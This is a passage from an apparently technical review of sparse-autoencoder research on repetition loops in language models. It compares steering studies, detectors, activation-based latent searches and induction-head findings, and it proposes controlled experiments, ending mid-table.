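With α = 600, ω = 0.5 and k = 4, the coefficient is 600 for the first token, 119 for the second and below 1 from the ninth onwards. With this steering, the model solved 16.8 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 5.8 percent without it. Simply starting the answer with "Since" gave 16.4 percent. The latent seems to do little more than promote "Since", which helps at the start of an answer but causes a loop if the promotion continues. An output-based search at a coefficient of 600 could have classified this latent as a repetition latent.

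Hiraoka and Inui had seen a related effect with neurons. For each model, they took 100 texts that contained no repetition and activated a group of neurons from the 51st token onward. They counted a text as repetitive if the same ten tokens occurred three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens. Activating repetition neurons produced more repetitive texts than activating random ones, but random neurons also produced many. Hiraoka and Inui attributed this partly to unstable hidden states, meaning that the model's internal vectors had moved outside the range in which it works normally. Activating 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B pushed its perplexity on Wikipedia text above 100, so the model also predicted ordinary text poorly.

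Hiraoka and Inui's random neurons caused loops, but the random latents of Yao and colleagues did not. These results are compatible because Hiraoka and Inui activated hundreds of neurons at once, while Yao and colleagues amplified about a dozen latents, or a few dozen if they pooled the lists. Most control groups will look harmless if the intervention is too weak to disrupt the model.

### Latents with different breaking points

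Suppose every latent causes loops when amplified enough, but the strength required varies. A search at one fixed strength would then select the latents that require the least amplification. These would cause loops when retested at that strength, while random latents would not. Yao and colleagues found this pattern, but it could arise even if no latent represents repetition.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen provide evidence that breaking points vary. They steered with different latents at a range of coefficients and compared the results with those from random directions. They scaled each latent's direction to length 1, so equal coefficients mean pushes of equal size. In Qwen3-1.7B, they tested two latents, one with a label about humans creating art and the other with a label about metaphysical questions. The table gives the share of outputs that their detector flagged as degenerate.

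| Coefficient | Humans creating art | Metaphysical questions |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 6.9% | 0% |
| −500 | 1.4% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| +500 | 0% | 4.2% |
| +1000 | 5.6% | 88.9% |

At +1000, the outputs for the metaphysical latent were mostly word loops or strings of unrelated tokens. Testing the two latents only at this strength would show that just one of them makes the model loop. The sweep shows that the metaphysical latent has little effect on coherence up to +500 and then breaks the model down.

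Size alone doesn't explain such breakdowns either. In Gemma-2-2B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified three latents together, which are all linked to how the model talks about itself as an AI. At a coefficient of 200, 58.3 percent of the answers about soup, car engines and flat tyres were degenerate, compared with 1.7 percent for random directions of the same total size. In Llama-3.1-8B, subtracting three latents damaged 20.8 percent of these answers, and random directions of matching size damaged none. In Qwen, however, random directions produced degenerate text more often (8.5 percent) than the latents of matching size (about 4 percent).

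In two of the three models, some directions cause loops much more readily than others at the same strength. This supports Yao and colleagues on one point, since their latents probably do differ from random ones in more than the size of the push. But the directions that cause loops most readily in Gemma relate to humans and AI, and the soup recipe filled up with phrases such as "human-made human-created". So a latent's direction can make it more likely to cause loops without representing repetition.

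Groups of unrelated latents vary just as widely. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen formed five sets of three latents that were active on ordinary practical questions and matched the total size of the push. Subtracting them from the residual stream produced degenerate text in 8.3 percent of outputs for the mildest sets and 54.2 percent for the worst. A single control group of random latents is therefore a weak baseline, because it can look safe or dangerous depending on which latents are drawn.

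### Loops that a detector misses

The detector used for these figures flags a text if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats one word at least six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen checked it against a second measure, the diversity ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by its total number of words and compares the result with unsteered answers to the same prompts. A value of 1 means steering did not change the variety of words.

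The two measures can give opposite results. Steering Qwen with three latents at a coefficient of −1000 gave an almost normal diversity ratio of 0.95, although the detector flagged 30.6 percent of the outputs. At +500, the ratio was 0.35 and the detector flagged nothing, because the text reused the same phrases and a small vocabulary without repeating any word six times in a row. The ratio is an average, so at −1000 very diverse strings of unrelated words probably offset the loops.

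The repeat score also depends on the variety of words, so it would detect the recycled phrases at +500. But the average could be near the baseline even if some responses loop and others are incoherent. Yao and colleagues report only averages for their random latents, so those latents may have damaged the output in ways the score doesn't reflect. Counting the looping responses and measuring coherence for both groups would show whether they did.

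### Latents that read and latents that write

A latent that responds to something in the text may not change the output in a corresponding way. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it writes. They measure both roles against the same list, the 20 tokens that the latent promotes most directly, which they find by multiplying its decoder direction by the output vectors of all tokens.

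The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent is most active that also appear in this list. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the latent strongly. They then look at whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with amplification minus P without it. It is close to 1 if amplifying the latent makes one of its own words almost certain to come next.

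Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores but output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few latents scored high on both.

Both input and output features cause loops under strong steering. One input feature is most active on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school school school", as though the previous word had always been "primary". Moderate steering with an output feature for "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and strong steering produced "hair hair hair". Loops can also repeat a phrase. Steering with a latent whose top token is "contact" made Gemma-2-2B write "the lenses of the lenses of the lenses".

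Arad and colleagues treat such outputs as a sign of too much steering. When searching for each latent's best strength, they discarded any setting at which words from the latent's list appeared more than three times on average in a text of up to 20 tokens. The search for repetition latents instead keeps a latent because its amplified output repeats itself. The layers it covers are also those where most latents promote particular words, at least in the Gemma-2 models.

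Selecting latents by their effect on the output still makes sense when the aim is to control what a model writes. Arad and colleagues made SAE steering two to three times as effective by dropping latents with low output scores. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (2026) reports only a weak correlation (about 0.3) between how interpretable an SAE's latents are and how useful they are for steering. It proposes choosing latents by how much amplifying them changes the distribution over next tokens, and this improved steering by 52.5 percent compared with choosing them by output score. A high repeat score under amplification doesn't identify what a latent represents, and neither do these two criteria.

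### Whose words are repeating

The words in a loop can help show how a latent causes it. If the latent promotes particular words, the loop should consist of those words, whereas if it makes the model copy, the loop should consist of earlier text. Hiraoka and Inui saw copying when they activated repetition neurons in Gemma-2B during a text about kitchen sinks. The model finished its current sentence and then began to reproduce sentences from before the intervention.

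Yao and colleagues print one example of each pattern. The "period period period" loop came from Gemma's latent 14137, whose label is "phrases related to durations and periods of time". The output later moved to "span", "time" and "duration". A latent for periods of time would promote all of these words, so the loop closely resembles "hair hair hair". This latent passed on all three sets of questions, and its output is the only text scoring above 0.4 that the paper prints for any of the 164 listed latents.

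Amplifying latent 20199, whose label is about names of places or people, produced the loop that copied the user's question. The repeat score was 0.74, up 0.51 from the score without steering. The repeated words had nothing to do with the label, which makes this latent a better candidate for a role in copying. But the paper places it in layer 7, which was not searched in any of the three models, and it is on none of the lists.

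The same check would take little compute for all 164 latents. A researcher could find the 20 tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most and see whether the looping words are among them. If they are not, and the loop copies earlier text instead, the latent would be worth testing at several strengths against random latents, with pushes of equal size and questions that were not used in the selection.

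## Finding latents by when they fire

In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team selected latents by their activations, unlike Yao and colleagues, who used output-based selection. The team collected loops that a model had fallen into without any steering, and looked for latents that were more active late in the loop than at its start. Because this method doesn't consider a latent's effect on the output, steering can serve afterwards as a separate test.

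### Comparing a token with itself

For each repeated token, the Qwen Team measured every latent's activation at the token's first occurrence and at its last, and subtracted the first value from the last. They kept the latents with the largest increases. Averaged over n repeated tokens t, the score of latent i is

Δᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ [fᵢ(last occurrence of t) − fᵢ(first occurrence of t)]

*Qwen-Scope* describes the score only in words and doesn't say how it combines the increases from different tokens, so the average in this formula is an assumption. It also doesn't give the number of loops or the number of latents kept.

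The comparison holds the token fixed because many latents respond to particular words, and a loop changes which words are common. Hiraoka and Inui compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before repetition began with its average over the 30 tokens after, without holding the token fixed. With this method, a neuron that responds to "red" would score well on a loop about red paint because "red" occurs more often there.

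Suppose a model writes "we went out to buy red paint red paint red paint red paint", with each word as one token. The repetition starts at word 8, the second "red". Consider three invented latents:

- The repetition latent has an activation of 0 up to word 7, then 2, 3, 4 and 5, and stays at 5.
- The "red" latent has an activation of 6 on "red" and 0 on every other word.
- The position latent has an activation of half the word's position.

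| | Repetition latent | "Red" latent | Position latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First "red" (word 6) | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Last "red" (word 12) | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| First "paint" (word 7) | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Last "paint" (word 13) | 5 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Average increase for the same token | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Average of words 8–13 minus average of words 2–7 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Holding the token fixed lowers the score of the "red" latent from 2 to 0 but leaves the position latent at 3. In a longer loop, the position latent would score highest. After 30 copies of "red paint", it would score 29, while the repetition latent would still score 5.

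The words just before the token can also differ. The first "red" follows "buy" and the last follows "paint", so a latent that fires on "red" directly after "paint" would get a positive score too. Comparing the second copy with the last would remove this difference, but it would miss latents that reach full strength by the second copy.

Because the Top-k rule keeps only the highest scores at each token, a latent can become active late in a loop just because other latents' scores have fallen. The scores before the Top-k rule, called pre-activation values, would show whether this happened. The Qwen Team used these values in another experiment to track a latent for Chinese over the tokens before a model switched to Chinese by mistake.

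If the Qwen3 models reach nearly the same state on each successive copy, as Duan and colleagues saw in a reasoning model, the comparison will probably give similar results with the last copy or a somewhat earlier one. But many latents may change together as the model settles into that state, and the increase alone can't show which of them matter.

### Activation and steering in Qwen3-8B

*Qwen-Scope* plots the activation of one selected latent over two responses from Qwen3-8B, one looping and one normal. In the looping response, the activation jumps near the start of the loop and stays high. In the normal response, it stays near zero. A randomly chosen latent stays near zero in both.

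The Qwen Team selected latents whose activation increases during loops, so the increase is expected. The timing is more informative, because a latent that tracks the length of the text would rise steadily instead of jumping. The low activation in normal text also supports their interpretation, although the plot covers only one latent and two responses. The comparison with a random latent adds little, because so few latents are active at any token that almost any random one would stay near zero.

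The Qwen Team then steered with the selected latents at a range of layers. Amplifying them on samples that had not looped increased the share of looping responses. Suppressing them on samples prone to looping reduced that share. The Qwen Team concludes that the latents are causally linked to endless repetition.

This is better evidence than amplifying latents that were selected by amplification, because the selection didn't use the steering results. But the two steering directions were tried on different samples, and steering that merely disrupts the model could start loops in responses that had none and break loops in responses that had them. Steering both sets of samples in both directions would help to rule this out, as would steering with random vectors of the same length. *Qwen-Scope* describes no such comparison for repetition. It does describe one for language latents, where subtracting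 the latent of an irrelevant language had almost no effect on unwanted switches to Chinese.

The SAEs may also fit the looping model imperfectly. The Qwen Team trained their Qwen3 SAEs on base models, before instruction tuning, but their examples of benign repetition are in chat format. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, trained on an open dataset instead of the Qwen Team's in-house data. Some of them read a layer's attention and feed-forward outputs separately. Repeating the search with these SAEs would show whether the same kind of latent turns up, and perhaps which part of the layer produces the signal.

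### The same latents in benign repetition

The Qwen Team found the same latents strongly active in both endless and benign repetition. They had assumed the latents would differ, since endless repetition is a breakdown and benign repetition is normal behaviour. They give two examples from Qwen3-8B, highlighting every token on which the activation exceeds 5.0. In one, the model follows an instruction to repeat the entire request before answering. In the other, it answers a multiple-choice question about the history of public relations, copying out each answer choice before discussing it.

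The latents therefore seem to represent something broader than being stuck in a loop, perhaps that the current text has occurred before or that the model is copying. They seem to fire without a long run of copies, since in both examples the model is writing out text that has appeared only once before. The multiple-choice example also makes it less likely that they respond to an instruction to repeat, because the model apparently copied the choices without being asked to.

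Two examples can't show whether the latents are *equally* active in both kinds of repetition. If activations were reliably much higher on loops than on quotations, a threshold could still separate the two. Testing this would take many loops and many quotations, with repeated units of similar length.

Because of this overlap, the Qwen Team used repetition latents to produce loops as negative examples for reinforcement learning. They had reduced unwanted language switching by penalising the activation of language latents during fine-tuning, but decided against doing the same with repetition latents because the model might have become worse at repeating text when it should.

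Research on attention heads suggests that different kinds of repetition share only part of their mechanism. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of human-written sentences and let them continue with greedy decoding, which produced repetitive loops in 82 percent of cases. For each of these spontaneous loops, they built a second prompt from two copies of the repeated text, which led the model to produce the same loop. They measured how strongly each attention head favoured the next token of the loop over the closest competing token.

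In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, two heads contributed to both spontaneous and prompted loops. A third head contributed only to spontaneous loops, and a fourth mainly to prompted ones. In spontaneous loops, the two shared heads peaked only in the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that once a spontaneous loop has produced a few copies, these copies trigger the same pattern-copying as the prompts with two copies.

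If Qwen3 behaves similarly, comparing first and last occurrences would mostly find latents for this later copying. A latent that helps to *start* a loop may already be active at the first occurrence and so show no increase. The parallel with benign repetition is loose, though, because a model quoting a question has to stop when the question ends, while a prompted loop continues.

### Latents for the word "repeat"

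A latent whose label mentions repetition may respond to words like "repeat" rather than to repeated text. In an early layer of GPT2-small, Neuronpedia labels latent 6412 as responding to the word "repeat". The tokens it promotes most include "repeat", "repetition" and "offenders", presumably because "repeat offenders" is a common phrase. Neuronpedia describes latent 2068 in the same layer as responding to "repeated" in connection with events or actions. Each is active on 0.007 percent of tokens, or about one in 14,000. In a middle layer, latent 5854 is active on about one token in 2,500, and Neuronpedia describes it as being about "repeat" and its variations.

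A latent for the word "repeat" responds to that word, whereas a repetition latent responds to the relation between a word and the text before it. "Repeat offenders face longer sentences" should activate only the first, and "the bus the bus the bus" only the second.

Searching labels for "repetition" will therefore tend to find latents for the word itself. It could also miss real repetition latents, because Neuronpedia draws its examples for these SAEs from texts only 128 tokens long, which leaves little room for a long passage to recur. The same-token comparison avoids confusing the two kinds of latent. If a loop contains "repeat", a latent for that word should be about equally active at the first and last copies, and so score close to zero.

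### Position, context length and confidence

Even when the token is held fixed, other things change between its first and last occurrence. Its position in its sentence or paragraph may differ, more text comes before it, and the model becomes more confident about the next token. A latent that tracks any of these changes could be mistaken for a repetition latent.

Some latents track position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma-2-2B active on more than 10 percent of tokens in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, they found some that tracked the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. Latents for position in the sentence or paragraph were most common before layer 10, while those for distance from the start of the text appeared throughout the model.

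Running the search on loops of complete sentences controls for sentence position. Each copy of a word has the same position in its sentence, so a latent for sentence position gets a score near zero. A loop like "period period period" lacks this control because it has no full stops, so the distance from the last one keeps growing. Position in the paragraph is harder to control. Adding line breaks to a loop may not help, because the paragraph latents that Sun and colleagues found were not affected by line breaks inserted only for formatting.

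Context length needs a control text of its own, because the last occurrence always has more text before it than the first. A researcher can take normal text in which the same token occurs at the same two positions and subtract the increase found there:

corrected score = (last − first in the loop) − (last − first in normal text)

In the example above, the control would be a normal text with "red" as words 6 and 12. The position latent would also rise by 3 here, so its corrected score would be 0. The repetition latent would keep its score of 5 if it doesn't respond to a single word that recurs by chance. *Qwen-Scope*'s plot of a normal response partly serves as the same control, since a latent that rises with text length should have risen there too if the response was long enough.

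Confidence is harder to separate from repetition, because repetition makes the next token easier to predict. A search for repetition latents could therefore find latents that track confidence instead. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) gives an example with "entropy neurons", which change how certain a model is without much affecting which token it ranks first. In one experiment, GPT2-small read 100 tokens of ordinary text followed by an exact copy. Entropy fell during the copy, and the activation of four of the six entropy neurons studied changed substantially. No other neurons in the final layer changed as much.

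The strongest of these neurons became more active during the copy, but it raised entropy. Limiting its activation to its average from the first 100 tokens reduced entropy by up to 70 percent. The neuron seems to counterbalance the model's high confidence when text repeats. A search for components that become more active with repetition could select this neuron. Switching it off, however, would make the model more certain of the next copied token, which could make a loop harder to leave.

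SAEs also contain latents of this kind. In layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues found a pair whose combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's output.

Text that is highly predictable but doesn't repeat, such as the alphabet, a count from 1 to 100 or a famous quotation, can serve as a control for confidence. A repetition latent should stay near zero on such text even where the model predicts tokens as confidently as it does in a loop, while a confidence latent should respond to both. The loops of Mahaut and Franzon could be another control. Their model wrote the same tokens with high confidence from the start in spontaneous loops but with low confidence at first in prompted ones. A latent that tracks confidence should show the same difference.

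### Looking for counterexamples

Research on reasoning has faced the same problem and shows how such checks can be done. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report latents linked to reasoning. Amplifying them raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2 percent and lengthened the written reasoning by 20.5 percent. But reasoning text has its own vocabulary, such as "wait" and "let us consider", and a latent may respond only to that.

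Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning latent. It should be much more active on reasoning than on other text, not activate on other text that merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and stay active on paraphrases of the reasoning. They tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, taking from each the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from other text.

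Then they inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into ordinary web text. Between 45 and 90 percent of the latents became significantly more active, depending on the combination. These figures include small effects, of as little as 0.2 standard deviations. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 percent of the latents showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

For latents that had passed this test, Ma and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one responds to and write counterexamples. A text without reasoning counted against a latent if it produced more than half of the latent's highest activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase of real reasoning counted against it if the activation was below 5 percent of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per latent. None of the 248 latents tested met the criteria for a genuine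 reasoning latent.

This test is very strict, because with ten rounds of attempts a capable model may find exceptions even for a latent whose label is mostly right. The result also doesn't show how common such exceptions are in ordinary text. Running the same procedure on latents whose meaning nobody disputes would show how many pass. Ma and colleagues point out that their results don't rule out latents that respond to a mixture of wording and reasoning, or reasoning spread across many latents.

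Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why SAEs might tend to capture surface cues. Suppose a cue such as "wait" has strength 1 along a single direction, while the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. Each of those directions has a strength of 0.1, because 100 × 0.1² = 1. If the sparsity penalty reduces every activation by 0.2, with zero as the minimum, the cue's activation falls to 0.8 and the others fall to zero. They prove a similar result for the Top-k rule that *Qwen-Scope* uses.

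Repetition should be less vulnerable to this problem than reasoning, because any words can form a loop and the same-token comparison removes most of the effect of particular words. But loops may share other simple cues, such as high confidence or a list format, and an SAE could represent those instead.

Successful steering doesn't show what a latent represents either. Ma and colleagues note that amplifying a latent for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer, even if the latent represents only the word. Similarly, the two-way steering in *Qwen-Scope* is evidence that the latents' directions affect looping, but steering a latent for confidence might have the same effect.

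Two changes to a loop would test the label more directly. Replacing each word with the same substitute every time it appears, so that "red paint red paint" becomes "cold soup cold soup", changes the vocabulary but keeps the repetition. Shuffling all the words of a long sentence loop keeps each word's frequency but destroys the repeated sequence. A latent that represents repeated sequences should remain active after the replacement and fall towards zero after the shuffle. If it remains active after both, it may be responding to recurring words, as the repeat score does.

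## Testing whether latents separate word, phrase and sentence repetition

A latent that responds to repeated sequences may respond only to sequences of a certain length. One latent could respond to a repeated word and another to a repeated sentence, or a single latent could respond to both.

A latent separates word repetition from phrase and sentence repetition if it meets two conditions. First, it is active when a single word repeats and close to zero when a phrase or sentence does. Second, amplifying it makes word loops more common but leaves phrase and sentence loops as rare as a random push of the same size does. A phrase or sentence latent must meet the same conditions for its own unit.

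Neither condition is enough alone. Gemma's latent for periods of time might meet the second, since amplifying it made the model write "period" again and again, but nothing suggests that it responds when some other word repeats. A latent could also respond to word loops without influencing them.

Neither central study tested this, although Yao and colleagues had much of the material needed to find which latents respond to each kind of repetition. Their 4,500 token loops repeat units of one, two or five tokens, but never a sentence, and they could have run these texts through the SAEs. They used the texts only to choose the repeat score, which doesn't record what is repeating, so their steering results don't distinguish the units either. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't break down its loops by unit.

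One detail in *Qwen-Scope* suggests that latents don't separate repetition by length. In its two examples of benign repetition, the same latents were strongly active on answer choices of a few words each and on a request of about 35 words. A latent specific to long passages would probably have been only weakly active on the short answer choices.

### Three steered samples

The outputs that Yao and colleagues print contain repeated units of different sizes.

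| Latent | Label | What repeats | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14137 | Durations and periods of time | One word, "period" | The model moves on to "time", "span" and "duration" |
| 20199 | Names of places or people | The user's question (12 words in two sentences) | Two of three runs are still looping at the end, and one leaves the loop |
| 15780 | Exclamations and phrases starting with "Oh" | A plea for help (11 words in two sentences) | The model offers reassurance, then writes "yes yes" |

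The length of the repeated unit may depend on the prompt and on the words a latent promotes, so the table may not mean that one latent is for words and two are for longer passages. Latent 20199 made the model copy the question, so the unit was as long as the question. With a one-line request, the same latent might produce a much shorter unit. (The paper names no model for latent 20199, but the number is too high for Gemma's dictionary of 16,000, so the latent must come from GPT2-small or Llama.)

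Exclamations usually open a sentence, so amplifying latent 15780 may have little effect in the middle of a sentence and a strong effect at the end. The model would then start another exclamation, and the self-reinforcement effect would make a repeat of the previous one most likely. This would produce a sentence loop even if the latent represents neither sentences nor repetition. By contrast, "period" can directly follow itself when the steering is strong enough, which produces a word loop.

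There are also too few samples. Suppose that amplifying a latent produces word loops 60 percent of the time and phrase loops the rest. A single sample would probably make it look like a word latent, and three samples would all be word loops with a probability of 0.6³, or 22 percent. Thirty word loops in a row, from different prompts, would be much better evidence, because the probability of that would be only 4 percent if a tenth of the latent's loops were of another kind.

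In two of the three cases, the repetition changes within one output. The repeated word changes in the output for latent 14137, and the output for latent 15780 contains both a repeated passage and a repeated word. Classifying either latent by word, phrase or sentence repetition requires a rule for such outputs, as well as results at several steering strengths.

### Loops with different origins

Mahaut and Franzon compared spontaneous and prompted loops and showed that different mechanisms can produce the same repeated text. The two conditions differed in how the loop started, but the repeated unit was the same size in both because each pair of prompts led to the same output. They also excluded loops of a single token, and in the larger models the average unit was about 25 tokens long.

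Spontaneous and prompted loops shared two heads (in layers 4 and 9), and other heads were tied to only spontaneous loops (layer 8) or only prompted loops (layer 10). The remaining heads also behaved differently in the two kinds of loop. In spontaneous loops, many heads each slightly favoured the loop's next token, and none clearly opposed it. In prompted loops, most heads had almost no effect, but a few favoured a token that would break the loop, and did so more strongly with each cycle.

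The model's initially low confidence in prompted loops rose sharply around the second cycle, until it was similar to its confidence in spontaneous loops.

Mahaut and Franzon then replaced greedy decoding with top-p sampling, which draws each token from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. In one example, the model had repeated a download link for a Mortal Kombat film under greedy decoding. With p at 0.2, it continued the natural prompt by repeating a link for a Justice League film instead. When given the prompt with two copies, the model kept producing the Mortal Kombat link even with p at 1. Across the dataset, loops prompted with several copies mostly kept their wording, while spontaneous loops varied more.

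These results complicate the idea of a single repetition latent. An SAE on the residual stream reads the sum of everything the heads have written up to that layer. A latent that mainly reflects the two shared heads would be active in both kinds of loop, most strongly around the second cycle. Suppressing it might stop a prompted loop but not a spontaneous one, which the many small contributions of other heads could sustain. A latent that reflects the layer 8 head might respond only to spontaneous loops, in which case a search using artificially copied text would miss it.

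There are two reasons for caution. Mahaut and Franzon estimated each head's contribution by translating its output into token scores, and did not switch heads off to see whether the loop stopped. Also, the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions and tended to produce very short units. This overlap may be due to the model's small size or its short loops, and the results don't distinguish between the two.

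### Copying after short and long matches

SAE research has found a distinction that looks closer to word versus phrase repetition. The distinction is whether the prefix, the matching text an induction head uses to copy the next token, is one token long or longer.

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the outputs of attention layers instead of the residual stream. Each latent's decoder direction has a separate part for every head, and the length of that part indicates how much the latent depends on that head. They used this to study two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small that seemed to do the same job. The latents most closely tied to one of them, head 5.1, included some that responded when at least two tokens matched.

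Kissane and colleagues then tested the heads without SAEs. They built strings of repeated random tokens and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that should come next. With a one-token prefix, attention was below 0.3 for head 5.1 and about 0.7 for head 5.5. With longer prefixes, head 5.1's attention rose above 0.7. They also took real text with a longer matching prefix and replaced a token so that only one prefix token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

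However, the prefix and the repeated unit can differ in length. In "gold gold gold", the last two words match the first two, so a word loop provides a two-token prefix from its third copy onwards. A sentence loop provides one once the model has written two words of the second copy. Head 5.1 should therefore become active in loops of every size. A latent that depends on it would distinguish the start of a repetition from its continuation, but it wouldn't distinguish word loops from sentence loops.

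Other latents in the same study were specific to one word. In a two-layer model, one latent activated just before "board" was due to recur, for example on the second "black" in a text that had already mentioned a blackboard. When the model read random repeated text, the latent was active only before "board". It did not activate after "on a chalk" if no "chalkboard" had come earlier, even though the model gave "board" a high probability. Kissane and colleagues found 586 latents that depended mainly on the same induction head, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for this behaviour, compared with 3 of 500 control latents.

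If larger models represent copying in the same way, they may have hundreds of latents for particular words about to recur and none for word repetition in general. Amplifying one of these latents would tend to make its word more likely. A search that averages over loops with many different words would probably miss all of these latents, since each is active in only a few loops.

GPT-2 Small also had more general latents, which responded when the current token had occurred before. These should be active in loops of any size, because every word in a repeated sentence is also a repeated word. Some latents in layer 10 responded to earlier occurrences of a token and lowered its probability. Such a latent could be very active during a loop while making further repetition less likely.

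Later research on attention heads has distinguished copying exact wording from copying meaning. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. They found token induction heads, which copy the next token, and concept induction heads, which copy a whole word even if it consists of several tokens. The concept heads attend to the end of the word, so for "windowpane", whose tokens are "window", "p" and "ane", they attend to "ane".

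Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads this way destroyed the model's ability to copy lists of random tokens but left its ability to copy English words intact. When they removed 32 token heads and had the model copy a sentence, it paraphrased instead, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". An intervention that stops a loop of random tokens might therefore let a loop of meaningful sentences continue in different words. A latent that responds more to sentence loops than to word loops may be responding to the sentence's meaning rather than its length.

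*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes induction heads as parts of larger circuits in which many features interact across layers. Such a circuit could represent the size of the repeated unit across many features, even if no single latent does.

### How a dictionary can create categories

Even a clear difference between two latents may come from the SAE rather than the model. One cause is splitting, where a large dictionary divides a broad concept among several narrow latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, for which an SAE may learn separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Repetition could split in the same way, by unit size or by something else, such as whether the loop occurs in a list or in prose.

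*A is for Absorption* (2024) reports strong evidence of splitting in Gemma Scope, the SAE collection that Yao and colleagues used for Gemma. It tested how well a classifier could recognise a word's first letter from a few latents. Using two latents instead of one worked much better for L, which suggests that the SAE had divided "starts with L" between them, but made little difference for N.

Another cause is absorption, where a general latent doesn't activate in cases that a more specific latent covers. This could produce a false sentence latent. For example, suppose the model adds a direction g to the residual stream in every loop, and a second direction s only in word loops. Let g and s be perpendicular unit vectors. The residual stream vector h is then g in a sentence loop and g + s in a word loop, ignoring everything else in the vector.

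An SAE with one latent for g and another for s can rebuild both vectors exactly. In a word loop, both latents have an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the second latent's direction is (g + s)/√2 instead, it can rebuild the word-loop vector by itself with an activation of √2, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. The latent for g is then active only in sentence loops, although the model's general signal is present in both kinds of loop.

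The latent's activations would make it look specific to sentence repetition. Steering could reveal the mistake, because adding g strengthens a signal that is also present in word loops. The dot product h · g would reveal it too, since it equals 1 in both word and sentence loops. This check is less exact in a real model, because other directions overlap with g and contribute to the product.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, cautions that a mathematical result of this kind covers only one simple family of dictionaries and doesn't show that the best possible dictionary would absorb anything. But absorption occurs in trained SAEs. *A is for Absorption* found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries, and the review cites average rates of up to about 0.35. Those rates depend on directions from trained classifiers, and these directions may differ from the units the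 model uses.

SAEs of different sizes can also divide the same activations differently. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that some latents in larger SAEs combine several latents from a smaller one, rather than being a narrower version of just one. In one of its examples, a larger SAE had nine latents, one for each combination of a colour and a shape. For repetition, a small SAE might have one latent for loops and another for names, while a larger one has a latent for loops of names. The larger SAE would then seem to contain a special type of repetition that the smaller one lacks.

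### Measuring activations by unit, copies and gap

A reader with an open model and its SAEs can test whether latents separate word, phrase and sentence repetition by independently varying the length of the repeated unit, the number of copies and the gap between them. One workable design uses units of 1, 4 and 16 words, with 2, 4 or 8 copies and either no gap or 15 unrelated words between copies, which gives 18 conditions.

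The three units should end in the same word. For example, the sentence could be "Last spring my uncle quietly sold his neighbour an old watch and a ring of gold", the phrase "a ring of gold" and the word "gold". Every text then ends in "gold", where the latent's activation is measured. Ordinary prose added at the beginning can make all the texts the same length, so that the final word is always in the same position. The units should consist of words that are single tokens, because the model receives a three-token word as a sequence, just as it does a short phrase.

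The gap condition distinguishes the length of the repeated unit from the distance between its copies. When a 16-word sentence loops, each word recurs 16 words later. A single repeated word also recurs 16 words later if 15 other words separate its copies. Without this condition, a latent that tracks distance could be mistaken for one that tracks sentence repetition.

The test needs many such sets, perhaps 50, with different vocabulary, because a latent may respond mainly to particular tokens. In Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning latents, between 30 and 78 percent of the top-ranked latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from just 30 tokens. Recording the probability of each unit at its first appearance also helps, because Xu and colleagues found stronger self-reinforcement for sentences that were probable to begin with. A version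 with the 16 words in the same random order in every copy would show whether the latent activates only when the repeated sentence is meaningful.

The following table shows **invented** average activations for two latents, A and B.

| Unit | Gap | A, 2 copies | A, 4 copies | A, 8 copies | B, 2 copies | B, 4 copies | B, 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
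| Word | 15 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
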